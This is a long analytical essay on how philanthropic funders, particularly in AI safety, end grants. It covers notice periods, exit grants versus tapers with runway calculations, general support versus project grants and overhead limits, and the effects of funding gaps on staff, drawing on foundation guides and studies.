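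Survival isn't always the right measure of an exit grant, because the grant can pay for an orderly closure, in which staff finish their papers, hand over their data and have time to find other jobs. A group that closes this way counts as a failure in a survival table, even though the grant may have achieved its purpose.

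## How much notice and tapering does an organization need?

Five exit grants are too few to show how long an exit from AI safety funding should last. Foundations in fields such as health, education and conservation have ended far more grants, and several have published their rules. Most aim to give a grantee at least a year to adjust, and longer if the grantee depends heavily on their funding. These rules are based on experience and a sense of fairness, and hardly anyone has tested them.

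### What established foundations do

*Ending*, a staff guide from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, describes three ways to close a line of work. In an "end", MacArthur lets funding lapse with about a year's notice. It may do this when a time-limited effort finishes, or when losing the money won't cause "catastrophic disruption". An "exit" may take two to three years and follows a plan to limit harm to grantees. A "legacy" phase typically lasts two to five years and funds work to secure what the programme achieved, such as publishing its research or building infrastructure that others can use.

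In 2015, the MacArthur Foundation dropped its programmes on housing, juvenile justice and conservation. Julia Stasch, who ran the foundation at the time, explained in Inside Philanthropy's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* that early-stage work and grants for specific proposals could simply end. Grantees with longer relationships got tie-off grants over several years, in amounts MacArthur settled in close consultation with them. Legacy grants could exceed the foundation's previous spending.

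MacArthur's test depends on how the loss would affect the grantee. Losing $500,000 a year is a nuisance to an organization with a $10 million budget but probably fatal to one with a $700,000 budget. A funder therefore has to know its grantee's accounts well to apply the test.

*The Effective Exit* (2007), a guide from GrantCraft, which publishes practical advice for grantmakers, includes a checklist that the New York Foundation used with its grantees as an exit approached. One item is that the foundation's grant should make up a decreasing share of the grantee's budget over time. In effect, the taper starts years before the exit, and the foundation's share falls mostly because other donors give more.

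GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013) describes a European foundation that supported women's funds in several countries and treated ten years as a rough limit on its support. It gave a strong grantee 24 months' notice, and gave two weak ones six months' notice and eight pages of detailed criticism. The board of one weak grantee fixed many of the problems and won its funding back, and the other grantee campaigned successfully for money elsewhere. Six months was enough for both, but a guide is more likely to include cases that ended well.

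Other funders' terms mostly fall between one and two years:

- Norris (2018), in *210 Goodbyes*, draws on about 210 final grants that she worked on as a programme officer or consultant. She recommends about 18 months of general support at the previous level, usually paid in full at signing. The conversation about ending should start at least one year before the exit, and preferably two.
- The Open Society Foundations offered up to 18 months of support when they restructured in 2021, and expected to spend $400 million on tie-off grants, according to Inside Philanthropy.
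- The Hewlett Foundation describes its practice in global development as a flexible phase-out grant of at least one year.
- The Kauffman Foundation's *Sunset grants* offers former grantees a single payment of up to $100,000. That would run an organization that spends $200,000 a month for about two weeks.

Some foundations refuse to make final grants. One programme manager told GrantCraft that grantees should not expect them, because whatever a foundation leaves behind ought to stand on its own.

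Grantees tend to want more than a year. The Erb Family Foundation, which is spending down its money, had consultants talk to nine grantees in two programmes it had left. Its *Considerations as We Exit Grantmaking* concludes that one extra year is often not enough, and that a funder should give grantees more time if it provides much of the money in their area. Grantees' preference is weak evidence about the right length, since they benefit from longer exits. The point about a funder's share is stronger, because when the main funder of a field leaves, all its grantees approach the same few remaining donors at once.

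Notice is useful only if it includes a date. GrantCraft quotes a practitioner who remembered an international donor that kept saying it would stay only briefly but never said when it would leave, so its departure came as a complete surprise. *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) draws on interviews with 30 leaders from 17 foundations. One of them said a funder may answer "yes", "no" or "we don't know", but should never create false hope with "maybe". *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026) acknowledges that very early notice can cause needless stress, while late notice leaves grantees no time to plan. It recommends reducing funding gradually over at least one year.

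These periods don't transfer directly to AI safety. Many of them followed funding relationships that had lasted a decade, while a first grant from Coefficient Giving in AI governance lasts one or two years, so a three-year exit would outlast the original grant. But AI safety organizations often depend on one funder far more than a typical charity does. Dependence should probably count for more than the length of the relationship, because it determines how many people lose their jobs when the money stops. Length matters mainly because it affects what the grantee could reasonably have expected.

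Short grants also limit how much notice a funder can give. To give a year's notice on a two-year grant, the funder must decide halfway through whether to renew, before it has seen most of the results. On a one-year grant, it would have to decide on the first day. A funder that makes short grants must therefore either give little notice or pay for more time with an exit grant.

### How exits go in practice

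The best-known study of what funders do in practice is Kibbe (2017), also titled *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*. Kibbe interviewed 19 people from foundations, grantees, intermediaries and consultancies about more than a dozen exits. She promised them confidentiality, so the cases are anonymous.

Some of the funders took great care. One foundation left whole lines of work after its new chief executive had consultants review all its grantmaking. After hearing from grantees, it adopted a five-year ramp-down with significant funding. Another foundation, which wanted to make fewer, larger and longer grants, had every unit cut its budget by 25% and put the savings into a transition fund. Staff could apply to the fund for final grants to the organizations they were dropping.

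The worst case in the study involved a foundation that had been building up a field. Its board decided to leave the field without warning its own staff, who learned of the decision about three weeks before they were due to see all the grantees at a conference and had no further funding to offer them. At another foundation, the board had committed to an initiative for five years, while the staff believed in and talked about ten. The board then declined to renew it, and only two of the ten grantees managed to continue the work as planned.

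Five years and three weeks are extremes. For ordinary cases, one of Kibbe's interviewees suggested that telling the grantee four months into the second year of a two-year project can be enough, since that leaves eight months. A large, long-term relationship calls for more notice, and the funder should ask whether its exit will mean layoffs.

Longer exits may work better, but these cases can't show whether grantees given five years did better than they would have with two. Only one of the funders commissioned an evaluation after leaving, and that funder didn't share the report. Kibbe notes that the other funders could not say with any certainty whether their grantees stayed strong. Her interviewees also referred her to other people to interview, so her sample probably includes more people who had thought hard about exits than a random sample would. The study is still good evidence of what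 can go wrong and of what careful funders believe.

In a 2026 interview with Grantmakers In Health, Jaime Vazquez, who worked on exits at the Omidyar Network, said that funders rarely return to measure the medium- and long-term effects of ending their support. Laila Bell of the Skillman Foundation, which funds work in Detroit, described a three-year step-down in funding that gave more money to the groups the exit would hit hardest. Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation, which may eventually provide some evidence of these effects.

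*Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019), from the Johnson Center for Philanthropy at Grand Valley State University, reports a survey of how foundations and nonprofits experience exits. The survey was sent to 407 members of Independent Sector, an American association of charities and funders. Seventeen foundations and 26 nonprofits completed it, a response rate of 10.6%. Most of the questions about exits went only to about 14 foundations that had ended a funding relationship and 18 nonprofits that had lost one.

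The foundations and the nonprofits gave very different accounts. Among the foundations, 64% had a formal exit plan, and nearly 90% of those said grantees had contributed to it, but no nonprofit reported taking part in planning an exit. The foundations most often said they had given two to three years' notice, while the nonprofits were more likely to report a year or less. Just over half of the foundations said they had written the exit into the grant agreement, but only one nonprofit (6%) reported this.

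Nearly 80% of the nonprofits said the exit had hurt their work, and more than 60% had reduced or ended programmes. Yet most had said they did not depend on the funder. One nonprofit the researchers interviewed had received grants for eight or nine years and then got less than three months' notice. It changed its staffing and programmes and began emergency fundraising. Its representative thought the disruption had probably cost more than the grants had brought in.

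A sample this small can show that such experiences exist, but it is poor evidence of how common they are. "Nearly 80%" means about 14 of the 18 organizations. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. Some grantees may also help plan exits, even though none in the sample did. If 15% of all grantees did, a random sample of 18 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

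The sample wasn't random, either. Behrens and Gordillo point out that foundations that had thought about their exits may have been keener to take part, and so may nonprofits that had suffered. Both tendencies would widen the gap between the two accounts. The researchers also couldn't match grantees with their own funders, so the foundations that gave three years' notice and the nonprofits that got three months' may be describing different exits. Funders didn't always rate themselves more kindly than nonprofits did, though. Nearly three-quarters of the nonprofits thought the funder had been transparent about the process, compared with fewer than half of the foundations.

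Nearly half of the nonprofits in the survey received more than ten foundation grants a year, and most still reported harm. An AI safety organization that depends on one main funder has more to lose if that funder leaves.

### How long the money lasts

Some of what can't be learned from surveys can be calculated from an organization's finances. For example, an organization might have $400,000 in reserve and spend $200,000 a month, with $120,000 of that coming from a departing funder and $80,000 from other donors. Once that funder leaves, the organization has to find another $120,000 a month.

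There are three ways the funder might leave:

- *Lapse*: the last payment runs out, and the organization learns only then that there will be no more.
- *Exit grant*: the funder gives $1.44 million, which replaces its usual support in full for 12 months.
- *Taper*: the funder gives the same $1.44 million over 24 months, at $90,000 a month in the first year and $30,000 a month in the second.

Suppose the organization finds no new income and makes no cuts. After a lapse, its reserve lasts $400,000 ÷ $120,000 a month = 3.3 months. The exit grant delays the shortfall by a year, so the reserve lasts 15.3 months. Under the taper, the organization is short by $30,000 a month from the start and draws $360,000 from its reserve in the first year. The gap then grows to $90,000 a month, so the remaining $40,000 runs out 12.4 months after the taper began.

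The organization runs out of money about three months sooner with the taper, even though the taper seems gentler. Its costs stay the same while the funder's payments fall, so it fails with nearly $350,000 of the taper still to come.

Few organizations would do nothing for a year, so the table shows how long the money lasts under different responses. New income starts in the first month and rises by the same amount every month, and the organization can save what it doesn't spend.

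| What the organization does | Lapse | Exit grant, 12 months | Taper, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new income, no cuts | 3.3 months | 15.3 months | 12.4 months |
| Cuts $40,000 a month at once | 5 months | 23 months | 22.4 months |
| New income grows by $2,500 a month | 3.5 months | 19.5 months | 16.4 months |
| New income grows by $5,000 a month | 3.7 months | Does not run out | Does not run out |

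In the last row, new income reaches $120,000 a month after two years and fills the whole gap. Over those two years, the sums are the same for the exit grant and the taper:

- Reserve at the start: $400,000
- Money from the departing funder: $1,440,000
- New income: $5,000 + $10,000 + ... + $120,000 = $1,500,000
- Gap to fill: 24 × $120,000 = $2,880,000
- Reserve after two years: $460,000

The exit grant and the taper differ only in timing. With the exit grant, the reserve rises to $790,000 after a year and then falls. With the taper, it dips to $325,000 in the first few months and then recovers. An organization that receives the money early can save some of it to create its own taper, but one that receives it late can't spend it before it arrives. This is a good reason to pay the final grant in full at signing, as Norris does.

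The result changes if the funder requires the organization to return whatever it hasn't needed by the end of each year. In the first year of the exit grant, the organization raises $390,000 of new income and has to return the same amount of the grant. It enters the second year with its original $400,000 and ends it with only $70,000, enough for about ten days. Under the taper, it would return $30,000 each year and still have its $400,000 at the end. A taper is therefore safer when the terms of the grant prevent saving. It may also suit an organization whose leaders would put off hard decisions while the full amount kept arriving, or whose other donors would see $790,000 in the bank and conclude that it didn't need their help.

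The organization with an exit grant lasts 23 months if it cuts its monthly spending by $40,000 as soon as it hears the news, but only 17 if it waits until the grant runs out to make the same cut. Notice therefore helps even without extra money. If the funder had announced the lapse a year before its last payment, the organization would have been in the same financial position as with a 12-month exit grant and no warning, and the funder would have saved $1.44 million.

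The growth rates are guesses, and $5,000 a month is probably optimistic for an organization that has never raised money widely. Norris reports that new fundraising positions can take three to five years to bring in more than they cost, and she advises against using a final grant to pay for them. Funders told Kibbe much the same, and one had more success bringing in new donors directly. In AI safety, new income also tends to arrive as one or two large grants. An organization with 3.3 months of runway might barely last until a new grant from Coefficient Giving, but not until the end of a Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

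Depending less on the funder from the start helps much more. If the departing funder had provided $60,000 a month instead of $120,000, the reserve would have lasted 6.7 months after a lapse. Almost no funder could afford an endowment that replaces the grant permanently. GrantCraft assumes that a cautiously managed endowment yields 2–3% a year, so replacing $1.44 million a year would take between $48 million and $72 million.

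### When a long exit is a mistake

In a generous exit, the funder spends another $1.44 million on work it has decided to leave, even though it thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. Kibbe found that final grants meant setting aside or delaying other opportunities. The foundation with the transition fund had to cut every unit's budget by a quarter to pay for it, so grantees it still believed in may have received less.

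How much good the exit grant gives up depends on why the funder is leaving. If the funder thinks a dollar given to the departing grantee does half as much good as a dollar given to the funder's best alternative, the grant gives up as much good as $720,000 would have done elsewhere. That figure falls to $144,000 if the grantee is 90% as good as the alternative, and rises to about $1.3 million if it is 10% as good.

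An exit grant can also keep a capable team together for a year on work that its main funder considers second-best, when some of its members could have joined a stronger project. Staff can still leave, but people are slow to leave colleagues while they are still being paid and their director is optimistic about new donors. The Hewlett Foundation argues that losing a funder can be useful because it forces an organization to consider whether its work is worthwhile. A long exit can postpone that decision.

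An abrupt exit can also waste money. An organization with 3.3 months left may have to abandon a study that needed six. The value of finishing the study may justify further support, though the money already spent on it does not. If six more months of support cost $720,000 and the finished study would do as much good as $1 million spent elsewhere, the funder should pay for those six months even if it thinks poorly of everything else the organization does. This justifies support until the study is finished, but not necessarily for a full year.

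A longer exit also gives other donors time to disagree with the funder, which helps if the funder is wrong or changes its mind. Good Ventures' reversal came too late for a group with only a year of money. With the 18 months of support Norris recommends, starting in mid-June 2024, the organization in the example would have lasted until late March 2026, long enough to apply for and receive a new grant. But this is one case seen in hindsight, and most funders that leave an area probably don't come back.

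The objection is much weaker against giving notice than against giving money. Notice is a small burden on the funder and helps staff find better jobs sooner. Its main drawbacks are that people may leave before the work is finished and that the funder has to decide earlier. Early notice may also change what a grantee will admit about its results. Even so, a funder that can't justify an exit grant can usually justify telling the grantee about its decision as soon as the decision is made.

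A long, well-funded exit makes most sense when the funder is leaving for its own reasons, provides a large share of the budget, and has some reason to think other donors will step in. The work is then probably almost as good as what the funder would otherwise support, so the funder gives up little by extending the grant, and the grantee has a good chance of using the time to find new support. A short exit is better when a project has reached its natural end, when the grantee has plenty of other income, or when the funder has good reason to think the work is weak and nobody else is likely to pay for it. If the funder thinks the work is harmful, it should pay only for what is needed to stop safely.

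A funder can leave quickly and still give an organization time to close. The organization in the example would need $720,000 to cover its funding gap during a six-month closure. It has $400,000 of its own, so a closing grant of $320,000 would be enough if the other donors kept paying and severance costs were small. That would leave the funder $1.12 million for work it thinks is better.

Often the funder can't tell whether new donors will appear. It could then pay $720,000 at once and promise the other $720,000 if the organization's new income reaches $30,000 a month by the sixth month, as it would at the faster growth rate in the table. An organization that missed the target would still have most of its reserve to pay for closing. The target would have to be fixed, or the second payment would become the "maybe" that experienced funders warn against. The target should count written promises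 from donors as well as cash, because otherwise an organization could miss it while waiting for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to finish its round.

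## Does it matter whether the money was general support or a project grant?

The organization in that example could save part of its exit grant for later because it was free to spend the money on anything. With a project grant, it would have had to spend the money on the named work. The form of the grant also affects who decides what to close when the money stops, and how easily a research group can drop an idea that isn't working.

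### How each kind of grant ends

A project grant has an end date. When that date comes, the funder has done everything it promised, so it doesn't have to decide to end its support or explain why. The grantee may have hoped for a second phase, but the funder can truthfully say that the project is complete.

General support usually has an end date too, but it pays for things the organization will still need after the grant runs out, such as its office, director, accountant and permanent researchers. If the funder doesn't renew, the organization has to shrink or find the money elsewhere, so the funder will find it hard to present this as a natural ending. One nonprofit told Behrens and Gordillo that general support was very difficult to replace.

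General support gave organizations more freedom than project grants did, but in the ten years before the pandemic it was only slightly more likely than other funding to last at least two years. Using data from the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), which surveys grantees on behalf of foundations, *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) reports that 57% of grants in that period lasted at least two years, 21% were general support, and 12.4% were both. This means that about 59% of the general support grants were multiyear, compared with 56% of the others.

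### When a research direction fails

A hypothetical research group has nine researchers, three of whom have spent a year on a method for detecting when an AI model is being deceptive. The method works on small models but has failed on every larger one they have tried. Employing the three costs $50,000 a month, and the group has $600,000 left to pay for their second year.

If the money is general support, the director can move all three people to a better project the following week and tell the funder in the next report. But nobody outside the group will make the director do this, so a director who is fond of the method can keep them on it for another year, and the funder may never find out how much of its money was spent on it.

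If the money is a project grant for the detection method, the group has three choices:

- *Ask to change the purpose.* The group has to tell the funder that the method failed and then wait for an answer. If that takes two months, it spends $100,000 paying people to continue work they no longer believe in. The funder may also refuse, since it never agreed to fund the new idea.
- *Return the money.* The funder can spend the $600,000 on something better, but the three researchers lose their salaries.
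- *Finish the project.* The researchers carry out the original plan and write up a method that doesn't work.

Finishing the project has some value because a careful negative result can save other groups from trying the same thing. But writing it up might take three months rather than twelve. In that case, $150,000 of the remaining money is well spent, and the use of the other $450,000 depends on the funder's answer. A group that expects the funder to refuse has a reason not to ask.

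If a funder promises to answer within two weeks, a group that asks to switch projects loses about $25,000 while it waits, instead of $100,000. The funder could also say in advance that it will normally approve a new project by the same team on the same broad problem. The group would then have much of the freedom of general support, and the funder would still learn that the original project had failed.

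If the funder leaves, a group on general support has all nine researchers at risk, including those whose work is going well, while under a project grant the six who weren't on the project can mostly carry on.

### Changing the purpose and returning money

In the United States and the United Kingdom, a charity that accepts money for a stated purpose generally has to spend it on that purpose, unless the funder agrees to a change or the law provides another way to lift the restriction. General support is much less restrictive because its purpose is the charity's work as a whole. American tax rules are stricter when a private foundation funds an organization that is not a public charity, such as a company. The foundation must then get a written commitment from the recipient to repay any money not used for the grant's purpose.

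Most of the practical details depend on the grant agreement. Survival and Flourishing .Com, a company that transfers grants from Jaan Tallinn, has a template agreement called *Grant Funding Award* with only five terms. The grantee needs the company's prior written consent to use the money for any purpose other than the grant's. The standard terms set no deadline for spending the money or for answering a request for consent, and they don't require the grantee to return what is left over.

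Even without a return clause, a grantee that finishes its project with $50,000 left needs written consent to use it for something else. The template also bars the grantee from transferring its rights in the grant. This could matter to a project that changes host charities, since it can't simply take the money with it.

The effect of such a restriction depends on how broadly the funder words the purpose. All 88 recommendations listed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round are for "general support", but 40 of them are limited to a named project, team or researcher within a larger organization. (About 86% of the round's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.) For example, Rethink Priorities was due to receive $166,000 for its Worldview Investigation Team and $28,000 for its AI Strategy Team. If the final agreements keep those purposes, each team can spend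 its money freely, but Rethink Priorities can't move money between the teams without permission.

Some grants define their purpose by who leads the research. The fund recommended $258,000 for "research led by John Wentworth", an independent alignment researcher. Wentworth could drop a failed idea and start on another while staying within the grant's purpose. The fund made two separate recommendations for the Agent Foundations Field Network, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. If the algorithm work failed, the network would have to ask before spending the $79,000 on technical research.

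How funders treat unspent money also affects how grantees spend near the end of a grant. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund was temporarily unable to make grants that ran past 31 August. One applicant, who managed a project with several grants, wanted to know whether any balance would have to be returned on that date, in order to decide how urgently to spend it. The fund lifted the limit and said that active projects could keep their balances. Without that assurance, a sensible manager would have spent the fund's money first and saved other donors' money for later, whether or not this was best for the project.

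### How one lapse affects the other grants

Project grants to the same organization are linked because the projects share overhead, such as the costs of an office, a director and an accountant. Suppose an organization has three project grants of $700,000 a year each, and its overhead is $300,000 a year. If the grants share this equally, $100,000 of each grant goes to overhead and $600,000 to research.

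One funder lets its grant lapse, and that team, a third of the researchers, leaves. The lease and the annual audit still cost the same, so the overhead doesn't fall by a third. Either the two remaining grants have to cover $150,000 each, which takes $50,000 a year from each project's research, or the organization has to cut its overhead to $200,000.

Funders may not allow the increase. Of the foundation chief executives who told Buteau and colleagues that their foundations made project grants, 56% said they sometimes or always limited the share that could go to overhead. The median limit was 15% of the grant. The table applies that limit to the example, assuming overhead stays at $300,000.

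| Grants remaining | Overhead each must pay | Share of a $700,000 grant | Shortfall under a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | $100,000 | 14% | None |
| Two | $150,000 | 21% | $90,000 |
| One | $300,000 | 43% | $195,000 |

The organization is just inside the limit with three grants but $90,000 short with two, even though both remaining funders are happy with their projects and are paying in full. Such limits are also low compared with what good organizations spend on overhead. Buteau and colleagues cite research by the consultancy Bridgespan that put overhead at high-performing nonprofits at 21% to 89% of total costs.

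Some funders have raised the overhead they pay on project grants. The Ford Foundation increased its standard rate from 20% to 25%, according to Devex's *What Ford's $2B trust-based initiative can teach fundraisers today*. At 25%, the two remaining grants in the example could cover all or nearly all of the $300,000.

If the three grants had been general support, the organization would still have lost $700,000 a year when one funder left, but its leaders could have chosen what to cut. They might have closed the weakest project, or made smaller cuts to all three while they looked for another donor. With project grants, the departing funder in effect makes that choice, and the project that closes may be the best one.

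### What studies of multiyear general support have found

Nonprofits that receive multiyear general support like it very much. Buteau and colleagues surveyed 212 nonprofit leaders in early 2020, with a response rate of 35%. When asked about the benefits of this support, 66% of leaders mentioned being able to plan, 30% having more time for their work, and 26% being able to invest in staff. Most saw no drawback except that the grants end. This is useful evidence of what grantees value, but most organizations would welcome more money with fewer conditions.

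Two larger studies examined what organizations did with such money. One followed the gifts of MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations since 2020. Her gifts had no restrictions on use and few, if any, on when recipients had to spend them. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), the last of CEP's three reports on the gifts, surveyed 813 recipients, 43% of those approached. It also compared recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits of similar size, subject and sources of revenue.

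The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's budget in the previous year. Nearly 90% of leaders said the gift had moderately or significantly strengthened their organization's long-term finances. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% in the comparison group, and recipients had about twice as many months of reserves. Half of leaders said fundraising had become easier, and 13% said it had become harder. Only 7% said a funder had told them it was stopping support because of the gift.

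The reserves are less impressive than they sound. A gift of 77% of a year's budget covers about nine months of spending, so an organization that saves more than half of it will have about five extra months of reserves. The tax filings show that the recipients didn't rush to spend the money, which was a common fear, but not that they became better at raising or managing money. Scott's team also chose recipients partly for their stable finances and experienced leaders, and the matching could not fully correct for that.

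The main limitation for studying endings is that most of the gifts hadn't run out, since only 15% of organizations had spent all the money. Fewer than 10% expected a lot of trouble paying for the work once the money was gone, though about a quarter expected at least some. These are forecasts by the people responsible for preventing that trouble. The gifts also differ from ordinary general support because many came as a surprise, and a recipient with no spending deadline can choose how long to make the money last, which an AI safety group that spends its whole grant on salaries every year can't do.

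The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme is closer to the usual case, because its grants had end dates. From 2016 it gave social justice organizations five years of flexible funding, part of it set aside for strengthening the organizations themselves. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) covers 289 organizations that received their first grants between 2016 and 2019. It draws on 110 complete survey responses, interviews with 27 grantees and four focus groups. Ford paid for the evaluation, which had no control group.

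In 2024, 83% of grantees said the programme had contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission, and 85% said they were more financially resilient than before it began. Their financial statements suggest a more modest improvement. The evaluators found enough data for 22 grantees, 17 of which had increased their unrestricted liquid assets. But the median increase in how long those assets could cover a grantee's spending was only 0.9 months, because many grantees' spending had grown too.

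The problems became more common as the grants approached their end. In 2021, half of the grantees reported no negative effects on their finances, but by 2024 only 15% did. More grantees also said that growth paid for by BUILD could not continue after the grant (30%, up from 16%) and that uncertainty about future funding had disrupted their planning (38%, up from 25%).

Late notice explains much of this. Ford's BUILD team aimed to discuss the future with each grantee at least a year before its grant ended. But in early 2024, 56% of the grantees that had started in 2019 still hadn't heard what would follow, although their grants were due to end that year. Some grantees had begun cutting back their BUILD-funded investments as early as the third year, so a five-year grant gave them only about two years of confidence. A shorter grant with a clear ending could have given them as much.

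Some grantees later received other kinds of Ford funding. One said it had gone back to managing several grants, which took more staff time and meant dealing with several programme officers. Another received slightly less money than before and no longer had funds specifically for running the organization. Ford still funded both, so their experience is evidence more about changing the type of funding than about losing it.

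Dwyer-Voss and colleagues also compared grantees by what happened after their first grant. Of those with a second BUILD grant, 91% said the programme had contributed to their mission to a large extent, compared with 77% of those still waiting to hear whether they would get one. But these groups had only 32 and 26 members, so chance could easily explain the gap. The evaluators point out that Ford may also have renewed the stronger organizations. Only five respondents knew that they would get nothing more from Ford, which was too few to analyse. The evaluators might have learned more later, but Ford ended the study after its first phase, partly because it was about to change leaders.

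Ford has since ended BUILD. Devex's *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't* reports that Darren Walker, the foundation's outgoing president, said ending BUILD was partly meant to give his successor a clean slate. It also reports that Ford plans to make flexible support part of most of its grantmaking instead. Outside BUILD, the share of Ford's grants that were both multiyear and flexible had already risen from 37% in 2016 to nearly 80%. Ford's grantees may therefore keep much of what they valued, but a popular programme of general support ended for reasons that had little to do with their work.

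Neither study shows how an AI safety organization would fare after losing general support. Scott's recipients had a median budget of $7 million, and only 8% were research organizations. The median BUILD grant provided about 18% of the grantee's budget, far less than the main funder of an AI safety group often provides. The BUILD results are still a useful warning, because even a grantee that got about a fifth of its budget from the programme found late notice disruptive.

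### The case for project grants

The BUILD grantees' unsustainable growth is an argument for project grants. A group with five years of flexible money is likely to hire permanent staff and take on a larger office, while one with an 18-month project grant knows from the start when the money will stop and can hire for that period. The project grantee's staff are also less likely to mistake a funder's interest in an experiment for a commitment to the organization.

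However, part of this advantage comes from giving staff less job security. One nonprofit leader told CEP that an organization with only a year of guaranteed funding sometimes offers only temporary jobs. People with other options may turn those down.

A project grant also gives everyone a natural time to ask whether an idea worked. The funder of the deception detector could agree with the group to stop work after six months if the method still fails on larger models. General support comes up for renewal too, but the funder is then judging nine people and several projects together, and can easily overlook one failed direction.

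Small grants also make it easier to compare ideas. Suppose a funder has $2.4 million and thinks each new research idea has a 20% chance of being promising. It could give two groups $600,000 a year each for two years of general support. If each group pursues only one idea, the chance that at least one is promising is 36%. The funder could instead pay for three-month trials of eight different ideas at $150,000 each. Its chance of finding at least one promising idea would rise to 83%, and it would have $1.2 million left to develop what it finds.

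But the two groups with general support could also test eight ideas in the first year for the same $1.2 million if both dropped failed ideas after three months, and they wouldn't have to write eight applications. The funder's choice should therefore depend on who is better at recognizing a failed idea and stopping. The researchers know more about the work, but they may be attached to it. The funder is more detached, but it sees the work only occasionally and may give up on ideas that needed six months. For many research questions, three months is also so short that the differences a funder saw between trials would mostly be due to luck.

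Foundations have become less convinced that project grants make results easier to judge. In 2006, foundation chief executives most often told the Center for Effective Philanthropy that project grants were better than general support for assessing grantees' results. By early 2020, the most common answer was that both were equally effective. The 2020 survey had a 28% response rate and measured opinions, so it is weak evidence about which type of grant gives funders better information.

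The chief executives did see one clear advantage in single-year grants, which is that they leave the foundation free to respond to new opportunities. A nonprofit leader in the same study described this less kindly as "keeping the exit door open". The advantage is real in AI safety, because a two-year research plan can be out of date within months. But researchers then need to be able to change their plans too, and general support gives them that freedom in a way that a short project grant does not.

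### Combining the two

Many grants fall between general support and a strict project grant. In Buteau and colleagues' survey, 73% of chief executives said their foundations made project grants with some flexibility. About a third said the grantee could spend the money freely within the project, while others meant only that the grantee could ask permission to change the terms. A grantee offered a "flexible" grant should find out which is meant before a project fails.

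A funder can also stop funding one programme and renew another, as Open Philanthropy did with Lightcone in 2023. Open Philanthropy describes the whole award as general support, including the exit grant. If the split between the exit grant and the money for LessWrong and new projects was binding, Lightcone could not use the latter to keep its other work going. Otherwise it could, and the split was mainly a warning that the other work would not be funded again. A funder that splits a grant should state whether the split is binding, because the grantee would plan differently in each case.

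When a funder stops supporting a project, it can avoid harming the organization's other projects by continuing to pay that project's share of overhead for a while. In the example with three grants, this would cost $100,000 for a year, one-seventh as much as renewing the whole grant. The organization would have a year to move to a smaller office or find another project, and the remaining funders' research budgets would stay the same.

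Alternatively, one funder could pay all $300,000 of overhead as general support and leave the projects to others. Any single project could then end without reducing the money available to the others. But all three projects would depend on the funder with the smallest grant. That funder would need to give the longest notice, because its departure would add $100,000 a year to the cost of each project.

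## What happens to the staff?

Research nonprofits spend most of their budgets on pay, so one that loses a large grant usually loses staff too. In 2025, Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and research programmes, asked the public for $954,800 to cover a year of work, almost three-quarters of it for its eight full-time staff. How laid-off staff fare depends on how much notice they get, whether they can find similar work, and how much severance the organization can afford.

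### From the first bad news to the last day

Leaders often learn about a funding crisis gradually. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Apart explained why it was trying to raise money in 21 days. It had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had outperformed on its previous one, but it hadn't realized how short of money the fund was. Slow replies from funders had then used up much of the remaining time. A director in this position may keep putting off telling the staff until one more funder replies.

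The first visible step is often a hiring freeze, which saves money and is easy to reverse. Layoffs come later, sometimes alongside other cuts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a nonprofit with 20 staff that lost about $1 million when some of its government grants and contracts stopped. It laid off five people, cut pay and put its senior leaders on unpaid leave for some days.

After the freeze but before the layoffs, the people who can most easily find other jobs tend to leave. A well-known researcher may get an offer within weeks, while an operations manager may need months. The organization then has to persuade donors to rescue a team that has already lost some of its best members.

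Leaders keep quiet about a possible closure while they raise money, because a donor considering a rescue is mostly paying for the team, and rumours can cause the closure by driving staff away. But secrecy shifts the risk to the staff, who may turn down other offers or sign a lease without knowing that their jobs are in danger.

Suppose a group has five months of money left. Its leaders think they have a 60% chance of finding a new donor if everyone stays, but only 40% if the news gets out and two researchers leave. A typical employee earns $7,200 a month, the average in Apart's budget, and needs four months to find a new job. If the leaders say nothing until the last month, each employee has a 40% chance of going three months without pay, an expected loss of $8,640. If they tell everyone right away, the staff can look for work while they are still being paid, but the group is more likely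 to close.

Some employees would accept that risk to give the project a better chance, but others, such as a parent without savings, would not. Secrecy leaves that choice to other people, usually those most attached to the organization.

Some leaders choose to close their organizations early. Arkose, a nonprofit that introduced experienced machine learning professionals to AI safety, spent a year applying to all the major funders of such work. With little money left and almost no feedback, it decided to close in 2025 rather than redesign its programme to suit funders. Closing early leaves more money for the staff but gives up any chance of last-minute funding.

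### What happened to laboratory staff when grants were late

The best measurements of what funding gaps do to staff come from American universities. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied people whose labs depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The researchers linked tax and earnings records to university records showing whom each grant paid. This let them follow people who had left research, whom a survey of laboratories would miss.

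Tham and colleagues focused on labs with a single R01, the NIH's standard research grant. They compared how outcomes changed over time in labs that waited more than 30 days for their next funding and in labs that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as one having more foreign students, but not for anything else that went wrong in the interrupted labs at the same time.

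An interruption raised the probability that a person in the lab was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%. This implies an increase from about 7.5% to about 10.5%.

About half of the additional people without US jobs appeared to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. These effects were larger for trainees (graduate students and postdoctoral researchers). Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people in labs without a gap, with the largest falls among trainees and other non-faculty staff.

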